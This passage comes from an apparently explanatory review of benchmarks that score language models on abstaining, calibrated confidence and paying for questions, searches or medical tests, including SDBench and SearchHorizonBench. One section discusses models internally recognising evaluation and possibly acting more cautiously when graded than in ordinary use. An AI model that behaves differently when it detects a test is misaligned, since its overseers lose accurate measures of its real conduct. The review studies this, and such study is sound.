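The special rule for uncovered questions affects one of the study's rankings. When Do Rosario and colleagues recalculated the scores with penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9, OpenAI's product stayed first throughout, but Google's fell from second to third at a penalty of 9. If correct answers to the uncovered questions had counted as right, Google's would have stayed second at that penalty, with a score of about 0.70 compared with about 0.67 for CustomGPT.ai's. The rule makes sense for a customer who needs every answer to come from the documents, but less sense for one who only wants correct answers.

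The researchers suspect that Google's approach would do more harm with contracts or medical records, where the model can't rely on facts it has memorized. That is plausible, but they tested only public facts.

Employees of CustomGPT.ai, whose product came third at a penalty of 4, ran this benchmark and released their logs so that others can check the scores. The logs show that the product declined to answer 289 questions that the documents did cover. In 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing, so declining was sensible. Most of the points it gave up were therefore due to poor retrieval, which making the model less cautious would not fix.

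Attached sources gave little protection against errors. Excluding the uncovered questions, 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources, and every wrong answer from Google's product had retrieved passages attached.

Without documents, GPT-5.4 answered 84% of the questions and got only 34% of those right. With documents, inside OpenAI's product, it declined to answer in 42 of the 54 trials on questions the documents didn't cover. Passages that lack the answer may give the model a clearer signal to decline than weak recall does. The two setups also used different instructions, so the study can't isolate the cause.

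Because the products weren't told the penalty, the results show how they behave in ordinary use, with the researchers' instructions and with reasoning off or at its minimum. This also makes a low score ambiguous. A product that answers at 62% confidence may be overestimating its chances, or its developer may have tuned it for customers who prefer a likely answer to none. Answering at 62% confidence is the right decision when the penalty is 1.

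## Tests of models that are told how errors are scored

The retrieval products' scores were hard to interpret because nobody had told the products the penalty. An open-rubric question avoids this by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues add a note after each question. For a threshold of 0.75, the note reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and states that an abstention earns 75% credit. For ordinary accuracy, it begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

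The note gives the threshold, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a penalty. The model still has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that with the threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain.

The proposal is for existing, widely used benchmarks to include a note on how errors are scored, since developers can easily ignore a specialist test of hallucination. A model that is cautious in ordinary use would then lose no points on an accuracy test, because it would follow the note and guess.

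### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues used a case study to ask whether a developer who looks only at scores would adopt a technique that reduces errors. In the technique they chose, a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and otherwise replies "I don't know".

In February 2026 they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the note. Each cell below gives the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

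| Model | Accuracy, no note | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, no note | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

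Without the note, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. The check raised every score when the note was included, partly because the check itself changed. If the note forbade abstaining, a model whose two answers disagreed picked the better one instead of declining.

In the table, the note alone raised Grok 4's score by 0.20 at a penalty of 1, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03. The check alone did better than the note alone for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about as well for the other two models. So asking a model the same question twice was at least as useful as telling it the rule, although it takes three calls instead of one.

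Abstention rose with the stated threshold in all but one comparison, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below the always-abstain baseline. At a penalty of 3, that means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, even though the prompt told them to answer only if they were more than 75% confident.

Gemini 3 Pro, at least, could have done better. Judging by its rounded scores, it got about 61% of the questions right and 9% wrong with the check and no note. At a penalty of 3, those answers would earn 0.34 points per question, compared with −0.13 for its answers without the check. At a penalty of 9, even the checked answers would lose about 0.2 points per question.

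### Penalties that barely changed behaviour

Wang and colleagues, who published the RiskEval test in January 2026, found that models barely responded to a stated penalty for wrong answers. They ran ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt described the model as "a careful expert test-taker", gave the points for each outcome and asked for a confidence level, but did not give the confidence threshold for answering.

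Abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty for errors rose from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence stayed flat too, as it should, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. A second version of the prompt, with an instruction to use confidence in deciding and abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even threshold themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below it. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. To compare penalties of different sizes, they divided each score by 1 + L, where L is the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, withholding these answers raised the ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69. GPT-5-mini's score, for instance, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

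All ten scores were still below 0, so never answering would have been better. The models were so overconfident that the threshold missed most of their errors. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence on these questions was 91%, but it was right about 7% of the time. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, at −0.004, probably because its average confidence was only 51%, so the threshold removed nearly all its answers. The gain on this exam came mainly from withholding answers. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, the outside threshold also improved every score, and nine of the ten models averaged above 0 across all penalties both with and without it.

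Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, report a similar result for 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam questions of MedQA. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the rest.

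Whether this is a mistake depends on the penalty. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Answering everything would earn it 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5, so it shouldn't abstain. Answering everything would lose it 1.6 points per question at a penalty of 25 and 9.1 at a penalty of 100, so it should never answer. The models in the sweep behaved much the same way at all four penalties.

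Grok 4's gain of 0.20 from a single note shows that a prompt can at least partly shift a model's trained habit of answering. Mohamadi and colleagues, who go on to train models with penalties, therefore go too far in concluding that prompts cannot override this habit.

### Abstaining often without following the threshold

A rise in abstention after a model reads the rule is also hard to interpret, because the model may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than following the rule. Moon designed a study to separate these two explanations. To follow a threshold, a model must have abstention available as a reply, apply the threshold to a probability, and have a usable estimate of that probability. The study tests each requirement separately on the same short factual questions. It uses 12 checkpoints, taken at three stages of training from each of four families of open models (OLMo 3,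 OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3).

The first experiment varied the stated threshold, both with and without the line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints on 500 questions.

| Stated threshold | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

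The line raised abstention by 50 points even when the prompt stated no rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention slightly with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have raised it.

Abstention was already at 93% with the line, so it could not rise much, but it fell without the line even though it had plenty of room to rise. Moon also tried eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

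Other wording changes had much larger effects. At a threshold of 0.75, asking the model to reply in a few words cut average abstention to 9%. Replacing the rule with permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%.

The consistency check across thresholds supports the same conclusion. Moon stated five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the line, the checkpoints declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. Individual checkpoints ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%. Random variation in decisions could cause some of these reversals, and reading a higher threshold might itself change a model's confidence in its answer.

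With the "I abstain" line, reversals were rare because the checkpoints declined nearly everything at every threshold. A model with confidence below 0.5 in almost all its answers would do the same if it acted on that confidence. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and declining most of them made sense, since its best guesses on them were right only 32% of the time. But the checkpoints in general had better information than their decisions suggest. When Moon applied the 0.5 threshold outside the model, as described earlier, the checkpoints answered 46% of the questions, up from 7% with the "I abstain" line, and 71% of those answers were correct.

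That comparison cannot show whether the models misjudged their chances or failed to apply the threshold. In a second experiment, Moon therefore showed a checkpoint its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 40% it should abstain in both cases, and at 95% it should answer in both.

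The study measures responsiveness by how far the probability of answering falls when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is the fall in cases where the decision should change, minus the fall in cases where it should stay the same. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

Failure to compare two numbers does not explain all of this. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and referred only to an unnamed quiz question, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. They could partly follow the rule, but not when shown their own answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the answer shown. But raising the threshold from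 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points when they had to judge their own chances of being correct, with the "I abstain" line in place.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 on the rule, using examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold that was not in its training examples. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding the request for a short reply made this model answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

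Abstentions were also hard to count. Without the "I abstain" line, a language model grader counted many replies as abstentions even though their first sentence contained no phrase such as "I don't know". A simple rule that looked for such phrases counted almost no abstentions for three of the four families. The results on whether the checkpoints declined the right questions also depended on which grader Moon used, so that part of the study supports few conclusions.

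### Why the studies disagree

GPT-4o shows the clearest response to a stated threshold. Kumaran and colleagues gave it multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions with stated thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose steadily with the threshold, which influenced its decisions about as much as its own confidence did.

GPT-4o still didn't apply the threshold correctly. In the researchers' fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold, in percent, was roughly

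1.8 × confidence − 97.6.

When the model was 80% confident, it switched from answering to declining at a threshold of about 46%, so at a threshold of 60% it would usually decline questions it should have answered. When it was 60% confident, it switched at about 10%. The models that answered everything at a penalty of 100 made the opposite error.

Differences in prompt wording probably explain much of the disagreement. GPT-4o's prompt told it to silently rate its chance of being correct, compare that with the threshold, then answer or abstain. Wang and colleagues gave their models only the points, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. According to Moon, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

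Spelling out the steps doesn't always work. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it would respond to a rule written without such a search.

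Telling models that they will be rewarded for abstaining might also help, even though an equivalent penalty for errors gives the same incentive. Moon describes a study called I-CALM in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues found in a small comparison that the two wordings performed about equally well, so the effect may depend on the model.

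The difficulty of the questions limits how much abstention can change. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 moves the threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75, which should affect only questions the model has between a 50% and 75% chance of getting right. A model that solves nearly all school mathematics problems will find few such questions among them. Overconfidence similarly limits the change on hard questions, because a model that believes it is 90% likely to be right on every question should answer them all until the penalty exceeds 9. That could explain flat abstention on Humanity's Last Exam at low penalties, but not at penalties of 10 or 100.

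A model's size also seems to affect how much it responds to stated scoring rules. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four final checkpoints abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did. In three families of open models, the larger model was more responsive when the prompt supplied the probability. But size alone isn't enough, since the large models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 barely reacted to stated penalties.

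The effect of the models' age is harder to isolate. The newest models tested by Kalai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues date from late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that some models have become more cautious since. The flat abstention rates of 2025 may therefore not hold for current models. Still, a model can decline more questions at one setting without adjusting to different thresholds, as the checkpoints with the "I abstain" line did.

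### Evidence from inside the models

If a model abstains because an internal confidence signal is low, changing that signal should change its decision. The most direct test is the steering experiment described earlier, in which Kumaran and colleagues added confidence patterns to Gemma's internal activity. The patterns moved its abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points.

This experiment shows that something in the model's internal state, closely related to confidence, can cause it to answer or abstain. It doesn't show that the model compares this signal with a stated threshold, because the prompt contained no threshold or penalty. The intervention also didn't improve Gemma's choices. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions it had been declining were not much harder than the ones it had been answering.

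Kumaran and colleagues also estimated how the steering worked. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because they measured the shift using the probabilities of the five possible outputs, and Gemma outputs whichever is most probable. A large shift away from the abstain option therefore reduces abstention almost by definition.

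GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence when choosing which questions to decline. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. These figures imply that it would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right. Yet the probabilities it assigned to its answers scored 0.90 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where chance gives 0.5, so a strict cutoff on those probabilities should have selected questions to answer much better. The prompt may partly explain the result, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

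Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible word or word fragment. They took the highest score among those that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that begin a phrase like "I don't know". The sign of this difference matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

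To find which parts of a model promote answering or abstaining, the researchers attached a dial to each attention head (which moves information between words) and each feed-forward layer (which processes each word's information separately). They trained the dials to raise the margin for answering over abstaining on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing every dial first towards "on" and then towards "off". Parts whose dials resisted the push were the ones that mattered, and they made up about 5% of the parts in a typical model. The parts that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

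Nguyen and colleagues then removed or amplified these parts:

- Removing the parts that promote abstaining switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. This confirms that they contribute to abstention.
- Removing the parts that promote answering also made the models answer more, switching 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering. It damaged their ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones much more than removing the same number of random parts did. These parts therefore carry information about which questions have answers, as well as a push towards answering.
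- Moderately amplifying the parts that promote abstaining cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstention on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Changing a threshold has the same kind of effect, trading one error for the other.

A small classifier that read the activity of these parts raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, on both kinds of question taken together, and cut needless abstention to 12.7%. So the models contained useful information that they did not use when deciding, much as an outside threshold showed for Moon's checkpoints. The information isn't confined to the circuit, since an existing detector that reads a model's full internal activity averaged about 79%.

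The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which most error penalties apply to, and its prompts didn't vary the stakes. Repeating the measurements at several stated thresholds could show where a model's response to the stakes fails. If a higher threshold doesn't affect the parts that promote abstaining, the model isn't using the stakes in its decision at all. If it does affect them but the decision stays the same, their influence on the decision is too weak.

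### Does stating the rule reveal the test?

A model that is given a scoring rule also learns that it is being graded. As an earlier section described, models internally distinguish evaluation from deployment, so a model might be more careful when it sees a scoring rule than when a user asks the same question. An open-rubric score would then overstate its caution in ordinary use.

The bias could also be toward answering. Wang and colleagues called the model an "expert test-taker", which might encourage it to answer, because most exams a model is trained on reward guessing. Their flat abstention rates are consistent with this but don't establish it.

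In a comparison by Moon at a threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 10% when the prompt asked the model to answer only if it was more than 75% sure, without mentioning a score, and 35% when the prompt listed the points for each outcome. The prompt with points also gave the model the exact words "I don't know" to use, which may have contributed more to the difference than the mention of scores did.

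Kalai and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model can see the rule. Students know when they are taking an exam and how it treats wrong answers, and they guess more there than in everyday conversation. Kalai and colleagues argue that models that face only accuracy tests with no stated rule are "always in exam mode". A stated rule lets a model guess on request and stay cautious otherwise. Claude Opus 4.5 shows some of this flexibility. Judging by its scores, it declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt stated no rule, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the note told it to guess.

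They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests can measure whether a model can work out for itself that a mistake about a lift's load limit is worse than one about an acronym. Tests with an open rubric don't measure this, since a model might follow a stated threshold perfectly and have no sense of the difference.

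The concession matters less for companies that build products on these models. They can state a threshold in the instructions that precede every conversation, so an open-rubric test measures almost exactly what they need. But they should test the full instructions, because a harmless request for short replies undid the caution that Moon trained into OLMo 3.

For general use, a better test would ask the same question with a scoring rule, with no rule, and with the stakes described in a user's words, such as those of a nurse about to give a child a drug. If a model is uncertain about an answer, its replies should show that in all three cases, though not necessarily by refusing to answer. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for "I would guess...", which is often the most useful reply to someone who can check the answer.

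## Tests in which every question, search or medical test has a price

The models in the previous section could answer or abstain, but they couldn't look anything up. Other tests let a model gather information before answering but charge for it, so the model must also judge whether a question, a web search or a blood test is worth its price. The best-known example is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*.

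### One patient in SDBench

The test-taker, a person or a model, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A gatekeeper model has the full published case and releases a finding only when the test-taker asks for it. A separate judge model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

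A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the test-taker orders a medical test. A program matches each medical test to a billing code and takes the price from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

In a case from June 2025, a 63-year-old woman has swelling and shortness of breath, and doctors have found thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, begins with three rounds of five questions about her symptoms, medicines, family and earlier scans. The replies include detailed CT and MRI findings. All 15 questions count as one $300 visit.

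At this point the system's leading diagnosis is an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which abnormal immune cells build up in bones and organs. The system orders three cheap sets of blood tests, and a normal IgG4 level moves Erdheim-Chester disease to the top. It then orders a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the biopsy tissue. All three support Erdheim-Chester disease, and the system submits that diagnosis, which is correct.

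The gatekeeper invented the IgG4 level, the biopsy report and the X-ray findings because the published case didn't contain them. In early trials it had replied "Not Available" to such requests, which hinted that the test-taker was on the wrong track. Invented results remove that hint, but they may be more conclusive than real ones. MAI-DxO had just listed the cell types and bone changes that would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, and the gatekeeper, which had been given the diagnosis, reported exactly those, whereas a real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis, but a result that is appropriate for the disease can still be unrealistically conclusive.

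### What accuracy cost

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. They rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to poor-value tests and check the output. One version also tracks spending against a budget, and another combines the conclusions of several panels.

| Test-taker | Correct | Mean spending per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
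| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three MAI-DxO versions in the table run on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On its own, o3 spent far more than the budgeted version for about the same accuracy. The prompt for the plain models never mentioned cost and told them to ask for enough tests to reach a diagnosis. The gap therefore reflects both MAI-DxO's better procedure and its instruction to save money, so it doesn't show that o3 judges prices badly.

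The procedure seems to matter. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The plain model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

SDBench reports accuracy and spending separately, so which version is best depends on how much a correct diagnosis is worth. The several-panel version costs $4,788 more per case than the budgeted one and is right 5.6 percentage points more often, which is about $85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. A hospital should choose the budgeted version unless it values a correct diagnosis at more than that. The version without a budget isn't the best choice at any value.

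### The comparison with physicians

Microsoft AI publicized the results in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which gives an accuracy of up to 85%, "more than four times higher" than the physicians', and adds that the system is more cost-effective. The 85% comes from the version that spent more than twice as much as the physicians did. The budgeted version supports both claims, since it was four times as accurate as the physicians and cost less.

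Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues, that 21 generalists are too few to represent the profession, and that the journal chose these cases because they are unusual. Nori and colleagues banned web searches because the published cases are online, and they acknowledge that generalists might refer such patients to specialists. They also point out that the test can't measure false alarms, because none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would lose little on this test but could harm patients in a clinic.

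The lack of a referral option may matter most. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist, but in SDBench the doctor had to name the disease. The 20% figure therefore measures how generalists perform on a task they would usually leave to specialists. It is good evidence that the models know more about rare diseases than generalists do, but it does little to show whether the models would make better decisions in practice.

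### Questions that change the plan

Unlike SDBench, Ask2Decide, described earlier, can show whether a particular question was worth asking. For each fact that only the operator knows, a solver has calculated the regret, which is the loss a planner risks by not learning that fact. Across the 43 planning tasks, Tang and colleagues score a plan's loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out.

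One task asks for the most profitable candy recipe. An unrecorded rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so missing this fact has a regret of 0 when the others are known. An unrecorded change in the price of maltose changes the best recipe, and missing it has a regret of 0.093.

Many important facts have a "twin", a similar fact that changes nothing. In a task with two vehicles, it matters that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. A model that asks questions without thinking about the plan should ask about both kinds equally often.

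| Model | Questions per task | Important facts asked about | Twins asked about | Loss of first plan | Loss if told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 39% | 27% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 36% | 31% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 36% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 2% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

No model asked about everything. GPT-6.1 Sol asked the most questions and showed the clearest preference for important facts, while GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. On 17 larger tasks, the preference nearly disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but covered only 24% of the important facts and 21% of the twins.

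Ask2Decide limits the number of messages but doesn't charge for questions, so a model saves nothing by stopping early. GLM-5.3 Flash made plans that failed on 98% of tasks, and an attempt to save on questions can't explain this. Even GPT-6.1 Sol asked only 3.3 questions on the easiest tasks and had an average loss of 0.18, though it made perfect plans when it had all the facts.

### Paying for a search by the token

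Ning, Li and Kong (2026) charge for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in *SearchHorizonBench*. They saved the state of a research agent partway through a question, then continued from it several times with the agent answering from what it already had, and several times with it allowed up to three more web searches. The gain from searching is the difference between the two success rates.

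A right answer earns 1 point, and the price per thousand tokens is 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 points. The middle price would suit someone who pays $1 per million tokens and values a right answer at 20 cents.

Any method of choosing when to search has to beat two fixed policies, always searching and never searching. On 400 test questions, searching raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At a price of 0.005 points per thousand tokens, the extra tokens subtract 2.9 points per hundred questions and the extra right answers add 4.2, so always searching scores higher than never searching. At double the price, never searching scores higher.

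Deciding well whether to search for each question could improve on both fixed policies. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, the gain from searching averaged 5.7 percentage points but varied widely (standard deviation 21.4). Ning and colleagues gave a selector two trial runs of each option at no charge. At the middle price, the selector beat the better fixed policy by 2.5 points per hundred questions.

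That advantage is hard to obtain without free trials. Predictors trained on past runs could identify which questions the agent would probably get right, but they explained less than 2% of the variation in how much searching helped. An agent may be unlikely to answer an obscure question correctly even if it searches, so low confidence alone doesn't justify paying for a search.

The two-probe check uses fewer tokens to decide whether to search. The agent answers each question twice without searching, keeps its answer if the two match, and searches if they don't. The answers matched 65% of the time. Skipping those searches saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two probes used 2,210, for a net saving of 1,241. The success rate fell by 1.87 percentage points. At the middle price, the saved tokens were worth only 0.62 points per hundred questions, so the check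 had a net loss of 1.25 points.

Even if the probes had been free, the check would have scored worse than always searching, because the 3,451 tokens saved are worth 1.73 points per hundred questions, less than the 1.87 lost. The test also had the agent produce a fresh answer after the two probes agreed. Reusing the agreed answer would save roughly another 700 tokens per question, which is not enough either. The check beats always searching only when the price is above about 0.015 per thousand tokens, and at those prices never searching is better than both.

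Kalai and colleagues got better results from a similar check, described earlier, but under different rules. Their system abstained when its two answers disagreed, errors lost points, and the extra calls were free.

### Valuing a question before asking it

Dong and colleagues tested their method for deciding when to ask a user another question (described in the theory section) on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping online from a request with details removed.

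The table compares the method, using GPT-4.1, with the best of several simpler policies. These either set a fixed number of questions (possibly none), let the model choose when to stop, or stop at a chosen level of confidence. The animal and diagnosis scores are totals for ten animal games, worth 1 point each, and one diagnosis, worth 10.

| Task | Price per question | Value-of-information method | Best simpler policy |
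|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (ask as many as allowed) |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (ask ten) |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (ask three or four) |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (ask two) |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (never ask) |

The best simpler policy changes from row to row, so a developer would have to find it by trial and error. The main advantage of the value-of-information method is that it needs no such tuning and never does much worse than the best simpler policy.

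It does worse when questions are expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks, it led at prices up to 0.05. At 0.05 it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, while stopping at 50% confidence scored 2.28. At 0.20 it lost 0.96 points, and never asking would have scored 0. It probably does worse at high prices because the model overestimates how much the replies will help, and this error wastes more points as the price rises. The model's probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

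The method's response to price also varied by task. When the price rose from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1 cut its flight questions from 1.5 to 0.8 on average, but its questions per animal game fell only from 11.8 to about 11.5. Because the method subtracts the price from the estimated benefit of each question, the model's estimates must have been well above 0.05 for most of the animal-game questions.

### Which designs reward abstaining

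In all these tests, the system gains nothing by declining to answer at the end. SearchHorizonBench accepts "UNKNOWN" but scores it 0, the same as a wrong answer. So these tests charge for information but not for errors, and a system should guess once it stops gathering information. This can also lower the value of information, as it did for both patients in the theory section.

Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, add the option of deferring a case. They replayed 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain. At each step, a small open model proposed a diagnosis and the next test, and a separate controller then decided whether to accept the diagnosis, pay for the test or defer the case at a fixed charge.

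Without the controller, the model diagnosed all 367 patients in the evaluation group and got 30.8% wrong, after an average of 1.53 tests. With the controller, it diagnosed 78.8% of the patients and got 16.9% of those wrong, after an average of 0.68 tests. Across all the patients, wrong diagnoses fell from 30.8% to 13.3%, while right ones fell only from 69.2% to 65.5%. If deferring scores 0, the model does better with the controller at any error penalty above about 0.2, even before counting the reduction in tests. The result is preliminary because the researchers had looked at the evaluation data during development. When they divided the development data in 20 other ways, the controller met its targets for error and coverage in only six.

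*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) charges for medical tests and separately counts the patients whom a model should have referred to a specialist but didn't.

### Who sets the price and what the simulator reveals

SDBench takes its prices from a hospital system's list. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses US Medicare rates in EDBench-CP, a benchmark based on 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, and shows each charge to the model. *GraphDx* (2026) has a language model estimate the price of each test, which is convenient but makes spending depend on that model's guesses. These prices exclude the patient's pain and waiting time.

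A price list also can't show how much money a system should spend for a better chance of being right. SearchHorizonBench and the tests by Dong and colleagues can, because they measure the price of information and the value of a right answer in the same points. Both use several prices, so they can show where a policy stops being worthwhile. Ask2Decide has no prices, so it isolates whether a model recognizes useful questions but doesn't measure whether it spends sparingly.

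| Test | What costs points or money | Who sets the price | Who or what supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench | Visits and medical tests | A US health system | A language model that knows the diagnosis |
| EDBench-CP | Examinations and medical tests | US Medicare | Recorded results |
| Ask2Decide | Nothing, but messages are limited | – | A simulated operator |
| SearchHorizonBench | Tokens | The researchers | Saved web searches |
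| Dong and colleagues | Questions | The researchers | Replies to closed questions |
| *Safe to Stop?* | Medical tests and deferral | The researchers | Recorded results |

EDBench-CP doesn't invent findings. If a model orders a test that the patient never had, EDBench-CP charges for it and replies only that no result is available. But the model can infer from that reply that the real doctors saw no need for the test, and Microsoft invented results to avoid this kind of hint. A designer who relies on past records has to accept one problem or the other. Inventing results seems riskier when the simulator has access to the diagnosis, while reporting them as unavailable seems riskier when a model could learn to use that reply as a clue.

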